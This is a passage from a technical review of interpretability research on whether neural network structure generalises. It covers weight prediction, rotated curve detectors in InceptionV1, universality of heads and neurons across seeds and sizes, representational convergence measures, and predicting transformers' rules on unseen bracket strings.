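Denil and colleagues mostly applied the rule during training. They chose beforehand which weights to keep, gradient descent adjusted only those, and the formula computed the others. In a convolutional network for the CIFAR-10 photographs, learning only 25 per cent of the weights had a negligible effect on accuracy. For a first-layer filter of 8 by 8 pixels and three colours, that is about 48 weights learned and 144 computed. In reconstruction ICA, a single-layer model similar to a linear autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input), they could predict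 more than half of the weights without a substantial loss. In their best result, they predicted more than 95 per cent of a network's weights with no loss of accuracy. They never predicted the final layer's weights, which made up about 1 per cent of the total in their network for handwritten digits.

Pixel distance works in convolutional layers because the positions within a filter form a grid. Neurons in a fully connected hidden layer have no natural order, so for these layers Denil and colleagues measured the similarity between inputs by covariance, which is high when two inputs rise and fall together across the data. Covariance should help predict weights because gradient descent changes a neuron's incoming weights in proportion to its inputs on each example. The weights on two inputs that always take the same value therefore change by the same amount. Computing the covariances requires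 data and an already trained layer below, so the researchers first trained each layer as an autoencoder and then fixed the similarities.

They compared the options on the digit network, which had two hidden layers of 500 neurons. Using pixel distance in the first layer and covariance in the second did substantially better than random patterns, patterns learned by an autoencoder, or ordinary low-rank training, especially when the network learned few weights. The advantage over random patterns suggests that the method used regularity in the data as well as the network's spare capacity.

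These results show that networks with predictable weights can perform well. They don't show that ordinary training produces such networks, because the researchers forced the weights to fit the formula. Denil and colleagues also mention that Lang and Hinton had tried a penalty to encourage smooth weights and found that it always reduced performance.

In their experiment closest to recovering a finished network, Denil and colleagues took features that five models had learned from images, kept a random few of the weights, and filled in the rest. They showed the reconstructions as images, which resembled the originals. A stricter test would hide a random tenth of a finished network's weights, fit the rule to the others, and compare its errors with those from always guessing the average weight.

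### Compressing and generating weights

Later work has fitted predictors to networks that were already trained. Choi, Glatt and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Accuracy and Parameter-Efficiency of Neural Representations for Network Parameterization*, trained a small network to output the weights of ResNets, a family of image classifiers. Its input is an address (layer, filter and channel), and its output is the grid of weights at that address. The order of filters in a layer is arbitrary, so neighbouring addresses hold unrelated weights, and the method first rearranges the filters to put similar ones next to each other. The reconstructed classifiers matched or exceeded the original accuracy with predictors more than 40 per cent smaller than the original network.

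Both the fitting of the predictor and the rearrangement used every weight, so this is compression, not inference about an unseen part of the network. The recovered accuracy also does not show that the predicted weights were right. In the second phase of training, Choi and colleagues trained the predictor to match the original network's outputs rather than its weights, and the early layers moved well away from the original weights while accuracy recovered. In a separate experiment, large predictors with small errors in the weights produced networks that did better than the originals. They attribute this to smoothing, which concentrated each weight matrix in fewer patterns.

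Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations*, explains why a small code alone is weak evidence of regularity. One can draw a smooth curve through the weights of any finite collection of networks, so that a single number, the position along the curve, identifies each network exactly. But the curve does not help predict the weights of a network outside the collection. Measuring predictability therefore requires counting the predictor's own complexity and testing the predictor on held-out weights.

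Zhang also reviews experiments on fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained language model. Researchers restricted the weight changes to a small subspace and still got good results, and larger models may need fewer dimensions. If all the changes lie in a known subspace of 1,000 dimensions, the changes in 1,000 suitably chosen weights determine the changes in all the others. But the researchers imposed the subspace, as Denil and colleagues imposed smoothness. The subspace also describes only the changes, so it doesn't make the original model's weights easier to predict.

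Other researchers generate weights directly. In *Position* (2026), Wang, Wang and Wang survey this work and argue that trained weights have a low-dimensional structure. Generators can in seconds produce adapters, which are small low-rank updates to a language model, and the results often match or exceed fine-tuning. Generating the full weights of the largest models remains an open problem. The generators mostly start from a description of the task or the architecture, so this work doesn't test whether one part of a model predicts another. *Position* also notes that transformer weights have no equivalent of the smooth relationship between neighbouring pixels. Their dependencies follow the architecture instead, such as those between weights attached to the same neuron or between attention layers that communicate through the residual stream. The pixel rule is therefore unlikely to carry over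 to language models.

### Rotated copies of one detector

Some image networks repeat whole detectors. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found copies in InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, that its design does not require. It had learned the same feature at different rotations, sizes and hues, and as mirror images. For example, ten of its neurons detect curves at different orientations. Rotating the image has nearly the same effect as reordering these neurons, a property called equivariance:

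f(g · x) = g · f(x)

where x is the image, f gives the neurons' activations, and g is a rotation that acts on the image on the left and reorders the neurons on the right.

The weights follow a similar rule. If T is a transformation such as a quarter turn, then approximately

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

so the connection between two neurons matches the connection between their transformed copies. Suppose four early curve detectors, a quarter turn apart, connect to four later ones. There are 16 connections, but the rule allows only four distinct kinds, one for each difference in orientation. Knowing how one early detector connects to the four later ones is enough to predict the other 12. Each connection is itself a small grid of weights over image positions, and this grid rotates too. In the case that Olah and colleagues display, an early curve excites the later curve of the same orientation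 and inhibits the opposite one.

The copies cannot all be exact. Ten evenly spaced orientations would be 36 degrees apart, and a 36-degree turn, unlike a quarter turn, does not map a square grid of pixels onto itself.

The evidence for equivariant responses is stronger than the evidence for equivariant weights. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) rotated images that activated one curve neuron and recorded how the other curve neurons responded. Each neuron responded most strongly at its preferred orientation, and as one stopped responding, the next began. For the weight rule, Olah and colleagues present a series of diagrams of neurons they chose for their simple connections, which make the pattern easy to see. They do not give an average error for the rule across a layer.

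Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure how much equivariance image models learn, including vision transformers, whose design does not favour it. Measuring equivariance in a model's behaviour would not be enough to justify the weight rule either, because a model can be equivariant without having rotated copies of its neurons, as Olah and colleagues point out. For instance, a linear layer could store the cosine and sine of an edge's angle in two units. Both values would change predictably under any rotation, but no unit would be dedicated to edges at 36 degrees.

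### Missing copies

*Curve Detectors* reports two large ranges of orientation, and some smaller ones, that none of the ten curve neurons covers well. The rotation rule would predict more single-curve detectors in these gaps, but they do not exist. Neurons that respond to curves at two different orientations partly fill the gaps.

Some of the missing curve detectors exist as combinations of neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the same network and found features that respond to curves at several of the missing orientations. The rotation rule therefore correctly predicted these features but wrongly predicted that individual neurons would represent them. Gorton describes the work as very early and gives examples instead of a systematic count, so it does not show that every missing orientation has a detector.

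The resemblance among curve neurons also weakens from one layer to the next. The ten curve neurons, which are in layer 3b, do not respond to curves of the opposite orientation, but curve neurons in the previous layer respond to them weakly. In the next layer, one neuron that looks like an upward curve detector also responds at two other angles, and it detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

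### A curve detector built by hand

If researchers understand the rules that connect a family of neurons, they should be able to write the weights themselves. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a circuit that detects edges, combines them into lines and small curves, and combines those into larger curves. At each stage, a neuron has positive weights along the shape it detects, and the same pattern repeats at other rotations. One of the researchers used these rules to set the weights of an artificial version without consulting the original values. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but the repetition reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50.

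The artificial neurons' responses to drawn curves approximated those of the natural neurons across a range of radii and orientations, but were less robust to colour and texture. This is good evidence that the description is sufficient for the main function, since 50,000 weights chosen without a correct rule would almost certainly not detect curves. However, the team compared responses, not individual weights, and had studied the network for months before building their version. The result confirms that they understood the curve neurons, but they were not predicting an unexamined part of the network.

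In a more forward-looking test, Olah and colleagues trained a new image model in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. The model classified images very poorly because they did not tune it, but it developed counterparts of several InceptionV1 families, including detectors for curves, boundaries and fur. They regard this as a successful prediction. The experiment tested which features form, not whether one neuron's weights predict another's.

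### Patterns of wiring that recur

Olah and colleagues call equivariance a circuit motif, a term from systems biology for a recurring wiring pattern. In InceptionV1, the pattern that combines small curve detectors into a small circle detector appears again two layers later, where large curve detectors form a large circle detector. The weight pattern that builds rotated detectors from detectors with no preferred orientation also reappears, with inputs and outputs swapped, where the network combines rotated detectors into one that ignores orientation.

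How widely such a pattern holds depends on depth. Olah and colleagues estimate that the vast majority of features in the early layers belong to a family related by rotation, hue or scale. Hue families continue until about the seventh or eighth layer, while in the middle layers rotated copies become less prominent and mirror-image pairs become common. Extrapolating from the first few layers would therefore predict too many rotated copies in later layers.

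The best-established motif in transformers is an induction head paired with an earlier previous-token head. A model can contain many induction heads, but several can share one previous-token head, so counting one type does not give the number of the other. The opposition between successive layers also recurs within a model, though not at every depth or in every model family.

Identifying a motif also requires a baseline for how often the pattern occurs by chance. In biology, a pattern counts as a motif if it is more common in the real network than in randomly rewired versions of it. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. If 1 per cent of pairs appeared strongly connected by chance, a search would find about 95 such pairs even if the network had no motif.

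The table compares the regularities, including two from small transformers described earlier. Only some of the accuracies concern the weights themselves.

| Regularity | Observed part | Predicted part | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth filters (Denil and colleagues, CIFAR-10) | 25% of weights, learned in training | The other 75%, computed in training | Negligible loss of classification accuracy |
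| Weights as a function of their address (Choi and colleagues) | All weights of a finished ResNet | The same weights, from a predictor over 40% smaller | Classification accuracy recovered, but early-layer weights differ |
| Rotated copies (Olah and colleagues) | Connections of one neuron | Connections of its rotated copies | Visual match in selected examples |
| Complete set of orientations (Gorton) | Ten curve neurons with gaps | Detectors at the missing orientations | Features found in several gaps, but not as single neurons |
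| Rules for building curves (*Curve Circuits*) | A description of the algorithm | Responses of the natural neurons | Approximate match on drawn curves, weaker with colour and texture |
| Shared frequencies (Nanda and colleagues, modular addition) | Five frequencies | Output weights | Error below 0.55% of the matrix's norm |
| Induction pairing (two-layer transformers) | An induction head | An earlier previous-token head | Idealised attention recovers 99% of the loss from ablating the head |

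### Superposition and the choice of basis

Some regularities exist only in particular coordinates. Suppose a neuron's input weights are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Averaging the two neighbours of the middle weight predicts it exactly. Reordering the weights to 0.9, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 changes that average to 0.2, although the neuron computes the same function if its inputs are reordered too. Reordering or rotating the coordinates does not change a weight matrix's rank, so a low-rank pattern can remain visible in a basis that hides smoothness or rotated copies.

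Superposition makes the neuron basis a poor choice more often. Suppose a neuron's activation is c + f, where c signals a curve and f signals fur, and the two are independent and equally variable. A later neuron needs only c. If it reads the mixed neuron with weight w, its expected squared error is proportional to (w − 1)² + w², which is smallest at w = ½. If a rotated copy of the curve detector has a neuron to itself, the best weight from that neuron is 1. The rotation rule predicts that the two weights are equal, but they differ by ½ even though the network uses both curve signals in the same way.

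Gorton found mixtures of this kind. One neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations, and the sparse autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve features and a third feature that still responded to both. With a stronger penalty on activity, the third feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger. The researcher's choice of penalty therefore partly determines how many curve detectors the network appears to have and which connections the rotation rule should relate.

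Even in a good basis, overlapping features affect one another's measured connections. Suppose a later neuron reads a feature with strength 1, and its reading direction also overlaps with 100 other active features by 0.05 each, with random signs. Their combined contribution is typically about 0.5, half as large as the signal. Only large predicted weights can stand out against this interference. If the rotation rule predicts that two features have no connection, a measured weight of 0.05 between them could be ordinary interference or a real exception to the rule.

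## Comparisons between separately trained networks

A rule that predicts some of a network's weights from others helps with a network that someone has already begun to examine. If universality holds, a circuit found in one network also predicts part of the structure of networks that nobody has examined. The easiest test compares networks that differ only in their seed, which sets the random starting weights. A claim that fails across seeds is unlikely to hold across changes in size, training data or architecture.

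### What it means for two circuits to match

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a location such as "layer 3, head 1" can't be what transfers. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so two models with the same architecture and data have no reason to put the same head in the same slot. He proposes five ways in which circuits in different models can correspond:

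- Function: the components do the same job, wherever they are.
- Position: they sit in the same layer, or the same fraction of the way through the network.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Relation: they connect to other components in the same way.
- Configuration: they occupy the same region of weight space or activation space.

Trott treats a shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. A researcher can learn more from the other four criteria, such as where to look for a component or which other components should accompany it. Induction heads are his best candidate for a universal component because their function, timing, relation to previous-token heads and approximate depth are shared across models.

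### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott tested timing and position on heads that attend to the previous token. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each trained from nine seeds on the same data. At 16 checkpoints he gave each model sentences from ten English stories and scored every head by

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), for i = 2 to n

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that the head at token i gives to the token before it, and n is the number of tokens. A head that always attended to the previous token would score 1.

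Strong previous-token heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. A single curve fitted to the highest score in each model at each checkpoint explained 95 per cent of the variance. Scores in larger models rose slightly earlier and faster, and peaked higher. The scores over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly, so the narrow window in which the heads appeared is better evidence of similar development than these correlations.

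Position was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest head formed in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, almost the only consistent pattern was that later layers had less of this attention. The positional results also changed when Trott scored heads differently, but the timing results did not.

The study measured only where heads attend, and a head can attend to the previous token without passing on that token's identity, which an induction head needs. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) extended the approach to heads that may help a model interpret ambiguous words. These heads appeared on similar schedules in one Pythia-14M model and one Pythia-410M model.

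Training can be consistent across seeds on average and still produce outliers. According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization* (2026), researchers who trained many Pythia-style models from different seeds found broadly stable training dynamics but also some outlier runs. Most models are released without such repeat runs, so a researcher usually can't tell whether a released model is an outlier.

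### When induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short window of training, in which models also become better at using earlier text to predict later text. The window did not coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small). When they trained some of the small models on a different dataset, the change happened in the same way.

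They also compared predictions on individual tokens before and after the window. After it, the models were worse at predicting the token after a repeated word when that token differed from the one that had followed the word before. An induction head would make that mistake.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, put the window at roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens for models of all sizes, and followed other components through training. They ran EAP-IG on Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training. The four tasks were the indirect-object task, choosing a later year, subject–verb agreement and choosing a pronoun of the right gender. At each checkpoint they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

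In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and the ability to choose a later year followed immediately. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as each model learned the indirect-object task or just before. Larger models did not always learn sooner. The models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned the indirect-object task at about the same pace as the one with 160 million.

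Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often the training data requires them. This would explain why the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same dataset, learn on the same schedule. It would also limit what we can infer from them about models trained on different data. A model trained mostly on computer code might acquire the same components in another order.

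### The algorithm stays and the heads change

Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the indirect-object circuit kept working the same way after it formed. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, lost that function late in training as another head took it over. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

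To test the algorithm itself, they divided it into steps and measured each step by path patching:

share = (effect of ablating the proposed components) / (effect of ablating every component that could supply that step)

If cutting the proposed heads' signal to the name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.4, and cutting the signal from all earlier heads lowers it by 2.0, the proposed heads account for 70 per cent of that step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that act directly on the output. They did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles. At a share of 50 per cent, components outside the description account for the other half of the step, so the test shows that the known algorithm persists but not that the model uses no others.

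The circuits' details varied more. The circuit in Pythia-160M had no heads that detect duplicate tokens, while the larger models' circuits did. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of words the model is about to repeat, reduced the right name's score in GPT-2 small. In Pythia they helped, because they mostly lowered the score of the wrong name, which appears twice. Inferring Pythia's circuit from GPT-2 small's would therefore have given the right type of head but the wrong direction for its effect. Circuit size also increased with model size, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

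All these models belong to one family, and the tasks are easy enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues think there might be less agreement between models on harder tasks, which more algorithms can solve.

### How well individual heads match

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads across training runs without choosing a task. They trained 26 versions of small GPT-style models, using 50 seeds for each version with 2, 4 or 8 layers and five for each 12-layer version. They matched each head to the most similar head in the same layer of every other run. They measured similarity as the cosine similarity between the heads' attention patterns on the same prompts (1 means identical). A head's stability is the average similarity of its best matches.

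In an 8-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. This dip in the middle layers was larger in deeper models, and stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. When heads could match heads in any layer, most still matched one at a similar depth, but middle-layer heads often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

Part of the dip may come from the way the score works. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours within the same model, which makes it easier to find a close match in another run, while heads in the middle layers are more distinct. Heads often attend mainly to the start of the text, which can make two unrelated heads look alike, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that 70 per cent of a head's behaviour recurs.

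Adding weight decay made heads considerably more stable in the deeper models and in those without MLP blocks, and barely changed performance. So two models can perform about equally well and still differ in how closely each resembles its own retrained copies. The residual stream seemed more stable than the heads, but Bali and colleagues measured its stability with centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is not on the same scale as the score for heads, and it has other problems, discussed below.

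Networks can perform similarly and still make different predictions. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much the next-token probabilities of language models trained from different seeds disagreed. During training, the models' predictions first converged, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, and smaller ones never did. Agreement came sooner and more reliably for frequent tokens and function words such as "the" than for rare tokens and content words.

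### Neurons that recur

Single neurons recur much less often. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, recorded the activations of five GPT-2 models with different seeds on 100 million tokens and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the others. With thousands of candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by chance. They therefore subtracted the best correlation available after randomly rotating each layer's activations:

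excess = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation after the rotation)

If a neuron's best matches average 0.80 and the rotated baseline averages 0.25, its excess is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold they say has no principled basis. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed. The share was 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M and 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the share may fall as models grow, but Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 small, so size can't be the whole explanation.

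Most of the universal neurons had clear interpretations. Some respond to one word, some to the previous token and some to a topic. GPT-2 medium has universal neurons that respond to individual letters, covering 18 of the 26. Universal neurons also differ statistically from other neurons in the same layer. They are rarely active, occasionally respond very strongly and tend to have large weights. A researcher can measure these properties in a single model and could use them to guess which of its neurons will recur in another.

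However, large weights are not a general sign of universality. Bali and colleagues found that attention heads were less stable in layers with larger query weights.

The proportions of different kinds of neuron were more consistent across models than the individual neurons were. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that raise the probability of a particular set of tokens became more common after the halfway point of the network, until neurons that lower such probabilities outnumbered them near the end. The pattern was largely the same in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

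*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) traced universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early, more than 80 per cent were still universal at later checkpoints, and ablating them significantly increased the loss.

The low percentages do not show that the models represent different features. If superposition spreads a feature over several neurons, two models can both represent it without having a matching neuron for it.

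### Do whole representations converge?

Comparing whole layers avoids having to match individual neurons. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, even when one was trained on images and another on text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Researchers often test it with CKA, which computes how similar each model's activations are for every pair of inputs, then measures how closely the two sets of similarities agree.

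*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two reasons why similarity scores grow with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Wide layers score above zero by chance, and the excess grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. Researchers also tend to report the best score over all pairs of layers, and two 48-layer models have 2,304 pairs to choose from, compared with 144 for two 12-layer models.

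Their correction shuffles the inputs of one model, so that a picture no longer goes with its own caption, and repeats the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. With τ as the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled analyses exceed,

calibrated score = max(0, (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ))

An observed score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5.

Gröger and colleagues applied calibration to similarity scores for 204 pairs of image and language models on 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after it. The share of each input's ten nearest neighbours common to both models still had a correlation of about 0.85 with capability after calibration. About 1 per cent of neighbours (10 out of 1,023) would match by chance. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each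 other, but not on the distances between them.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied that this comparison changed two things at once, because the neighbour measure is local and does not compare distances, while CKA is global and does. They added a global measure that does not compare distances. For each model, they linked all the inputs into the tree with the smallest total length, then counted the links that two models' trees shared. After calibration, this overlap also generally grew with capability, so the convergence is not confined to close neighbours. The trend flattened when they also required the distances to agree.

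Their stricter settings ask for a great deal, though. Each shared link counts in proportion to

exp(−|log(distance in model 1 / distance in model 2)| / τ)

where the distances are rescaled to be comparable and τ now sets the tolerance. With τ = 0.01, a 1 per cent mismatch cuts a link's weight to 0.37, and a 10 per cent mismatch reduces it almost to zero. Few would expect two models to agree that closely, so the weak result at these settings says little about whether their distances are roughly similar.

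*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge a claim of convergence without knowing which differences count as irrelevant. Suppose a measure ignores any invertible linear transformation, and each model represents three inputs by three independent vectors in three dimensions. A linear map can turn any such set of vectors into any other, so the models score as identical whatever they have learned. At the other extreme, models of different widths will generally fail a measure that requires distances to match exactly.

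Even good evidence that two models' representations converge constrains their circuits only loosely. It indicates which inputs both models treat as similar, but not which components compute the similarity or how later layers use it. For example, the clock and pizza networks start from the same circular representations but use them differently.

### Transformers and other architectures

Networks with different architectures have fewer parts that could correspond. Mamba and RWKV language models have no transformer attention heads, so a claim about a head has no direct counterpart in them, though a claim about a function might. Bali and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, who followed six seeds each of Pythia-, Mamba- and RWKV-style models through training. According to its title, the phases of language-model behaviour are consistent across architecture, training data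 and scale. That supports predictions about the order in which abilities appear, but not about the mechanisms behind them.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report that convolutional and transformer diffusion models, which turn random noise into images, produce nearly identical images from the same noise. They attribute such agreement partly to the data, since images and text have statistical regularities that any successful network must use. They add that researchers do not yet know how widely, or how far, representations converge.

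### Similar activity from different parameters

Biologists have evidence that neural circuits with different components can behave alike. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell network that drives a rhythm in the crustacean stomach. They varied connection strengths and cell properties, and found that widely different combinations produced virtually indistinguishable activity.

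A low gain with a strong connection can produce the same output as a high gain with a weak one. For example, a network with gain 2 and strength 3 and a network with gain 1 and strength 6 both turn an input of 1 into 6. If each gain drops by 1, the first network outputs 3 and the second outputs 0. Two models that agree on every test can therefore respond differently to the same ablation. Averaging the parameters of the two example networks doesn't produce a typical network, because a gain of 1.5 and a strength of 4.5 turn the same input into 6.75.

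The simulation used the same three cells throughout, so it gives more reason for caution about parameters than about a circuit's general plan. It also sampled parameters directly, whereas training on the same data may lead networks to a narrower range of solutions. Trott notes that biologists still generalise about cell types despite this variety, using function, timing and connections, and he modelled his framework on theirs.

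### Which claims carry over

Someone who had worked out the indirect-object circuit in Pythia-160M could have predicted much about Pythia-2.8B, which has the same main types of head, connected in the same way. They would have been wrong to predict that the larger model had no duplicate-token heads, and they could not have used the smaller circuit to predict the layer and index of any head.

| Claim about another model | Does it transfer? | Where researchers have tested it |
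|---|---|---|
| The same main algorithm | Mostly, for simple tasks, with some steps added or missing | Pythia models of 160M to 2.8B parameters |
| The order and approximate timing in which components appear | Yes, among models trained on the same data | Pythia models of different sizes, and different seeds for previous-token heads |
| Which types of component supply which others | Mostly | Indirect-object circuits in Pythia models |
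| The depth of a component | Roughly at best | Seeds and sizes of small GPT-style and Pythia models |
| A particular neuron | Seldom, about 1 to 4 per cent | Seeds of GPT-2 and Pythia-160M |
| A particular head or edge | No, since the numbering of heads is arbitrary and their roles can change during training | Seeds, sizes and training checkpoints |

The evidence for timing depends most on shared training data, and the evidence for algorithms comes from tasks that a small model can learn. A researcher extending either claim to a much larger model trained on different text would need to check a few of the predicted components directly, for instance by looking for the head that should supply an induction head with its input. Forecasting a model's behaviour from a population of other models does not require matching components, but it predicts only outputs, not structure.

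## Predictions about unseen inputs

Anyone with access to a network can test an explanation of it on new inputs by running the network, but few researchers have made predictions before doing so. Their results differ on whether a structure has to cause a behaviour in order to predict it.

### Two rules that fit the same strings

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The valid training strings were properly nested, so they also had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the invalid ones had unequal numbers. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting, and its answers on those strings couldn't show which rule it had learned. The test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing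 brackets in an improper order, so the two rules gave different answers.

| String | Where it appears | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | training | valid | valid |
| `((()` | training | invalid | invalid |
| `())(` | test only | valid | invalid |
| `))((` | test only | valid | invalid |

Li and colleagues trained 270 networks, 15 with different random seeds for each combination of depth (one to three layers), heads per layer (two or four) and weight decay (three strengths). All of them reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings. Sixty-six networks accepted every test string, as the counting rule requires, and 61 of these had one layer. Another 28, all with two or three layers, rejected at least 90 per cent of the test strings. Most of the others fell in between.

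### Heads that forecast the rule

A bracket breaks the nesting rule if, by that point in the string, more brackets have closed than opened. In `())(`, the third bracket breaks the rule. Li and colleagues examined how much each head attends to each bracket from the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. They called a head hierarchical if its attention cleanly separated rule-breaking brackets from the others in at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contain both.

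They then predicted that any network with such a head would follow the nesting rule on the test strings, that is, reject more than half of them. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head did so. About a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head, so the prediction missed them.

In a stricter test, they fitted predictors on 150 randomly chosen networks and applied them to the other 120. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5.

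| Predictor | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other networks with the same training settings were available for comparison, those settings predicted a network's rule better than internal evidence did. For a new combination of depth and weight decay, the settings were almost useless, but the internal evidence still helped. General statistics that don't involve nesting, such as the average position a head attends to, did slightly better than the hierarchical heads, so in this experiment interpretation made the prediction easier to understand but not more accurate.

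Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 language models that turned statements into questions. The models had about 19 million parameters each and differed only in their random seeds. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule moves the main auxiliary verb, "does", to the front, while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't". The familiar sentences fitted both rules because their main auxiliary always came first. In 59 models, an attention head attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences, and 76 per cent of these models followed the hierarchical rule on new sentences. Of all the models that followed the hierarchical rule on new sentences, 85 per cent had such a head.

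The head is a weaker signal here. The reported figures imply that about two-thirds of the 79 models followed the hierarchical rule. Finding the head therefore raises the probability that a model follows the rule from about 67 to 76 per cent, and not finding it lowers the probability to about 40 per cent. One reason may be that a head that attends to the first auxiliary would pass the same test on familiar sentences.

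### Removing the heads that predict the rule

To find out whether the hierarchical heads produce the nesting rule, Li and colleagues forced every head in the bracket networks to spread its attention evenly. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 per cent on average. On the test strings, the effect depended on the type of head.

Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the rule-breaking brackets. Evening out the attention in networks with these heads made them follow the nesting rule less, as one would expect if the heads help to implement it. Sign-matching heads attend to rule-breaking brackets only if the last bracket in the string also breaks the rule, and otherwise attend to the rest. The last bracket of a test string never breaks the rule, because the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets by then. Evening out the attention made networks with sign-matching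 heads reject more of the test strings, so these heads had been making the networks follow the nesting rule less, even though their presence predicted that the networks would follow it.

This reversal appears when Li and colleagues sort the heads by what they do on the test strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings became violation-detecting on the test strings. When they sorted the heads by behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. A researcher with only the familiar strings could have predicted the rule from these heads, but not which heads would oppose it on the test strings.

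Ablating the predictive heads in the question models changed the rate at which the models followed the hierarchical rule by less than one percentage point on average. The heads could still predict use of the rule if the same course of training tends to produce both. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be by-products of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

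Across the bracket networks, the damage from ablating a component on familiar strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with the damage on test strings. Li and colleagues suspect that backup components compensate for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on others. A component that seems unimportant in an ordinary ablation study can therefore matter a great deal on new inputs.

### A leftover circuit

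Eighteen of the bracket networks followed neither rule on the test strings. They accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, so they accepted `())(` and rejected `))((`. On strings like those in training, this rule alone would accept every valid string and half of the invalid ones, for an accuracy of 75 per cent. The networks scored at least 99 per cent there, so they must also have had a better mechanism.

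All 18 networks had one layer and were trained without weight decay, and every one-layer network trained with weight decay learned to count. Some networks that ended up counting seemed to go through a first-bracket stage earlier in training. Li and colleagues infer that the first-bracket check is a vestigial circuit, useful early in training and left over after a better mechanism made it unnecessary. Weight decay would tend to remove it by shrinking weights that no longer reduce the error. Their evidence is behavioural, since they did not locate the circuit in the weights.

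Such a check could have no effect on familiar strings and still determine the answer on new ones. Suppose the network accepts a string exactly when it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the first bracket opens. Every valid training string passes the first-bracket check, because a nested string can't start with a closing bracket, and every invalid one already fails the count. The check therefore never changes an answer in training. The test strings all have equal numbers, so the first bracket alone determines the answer.

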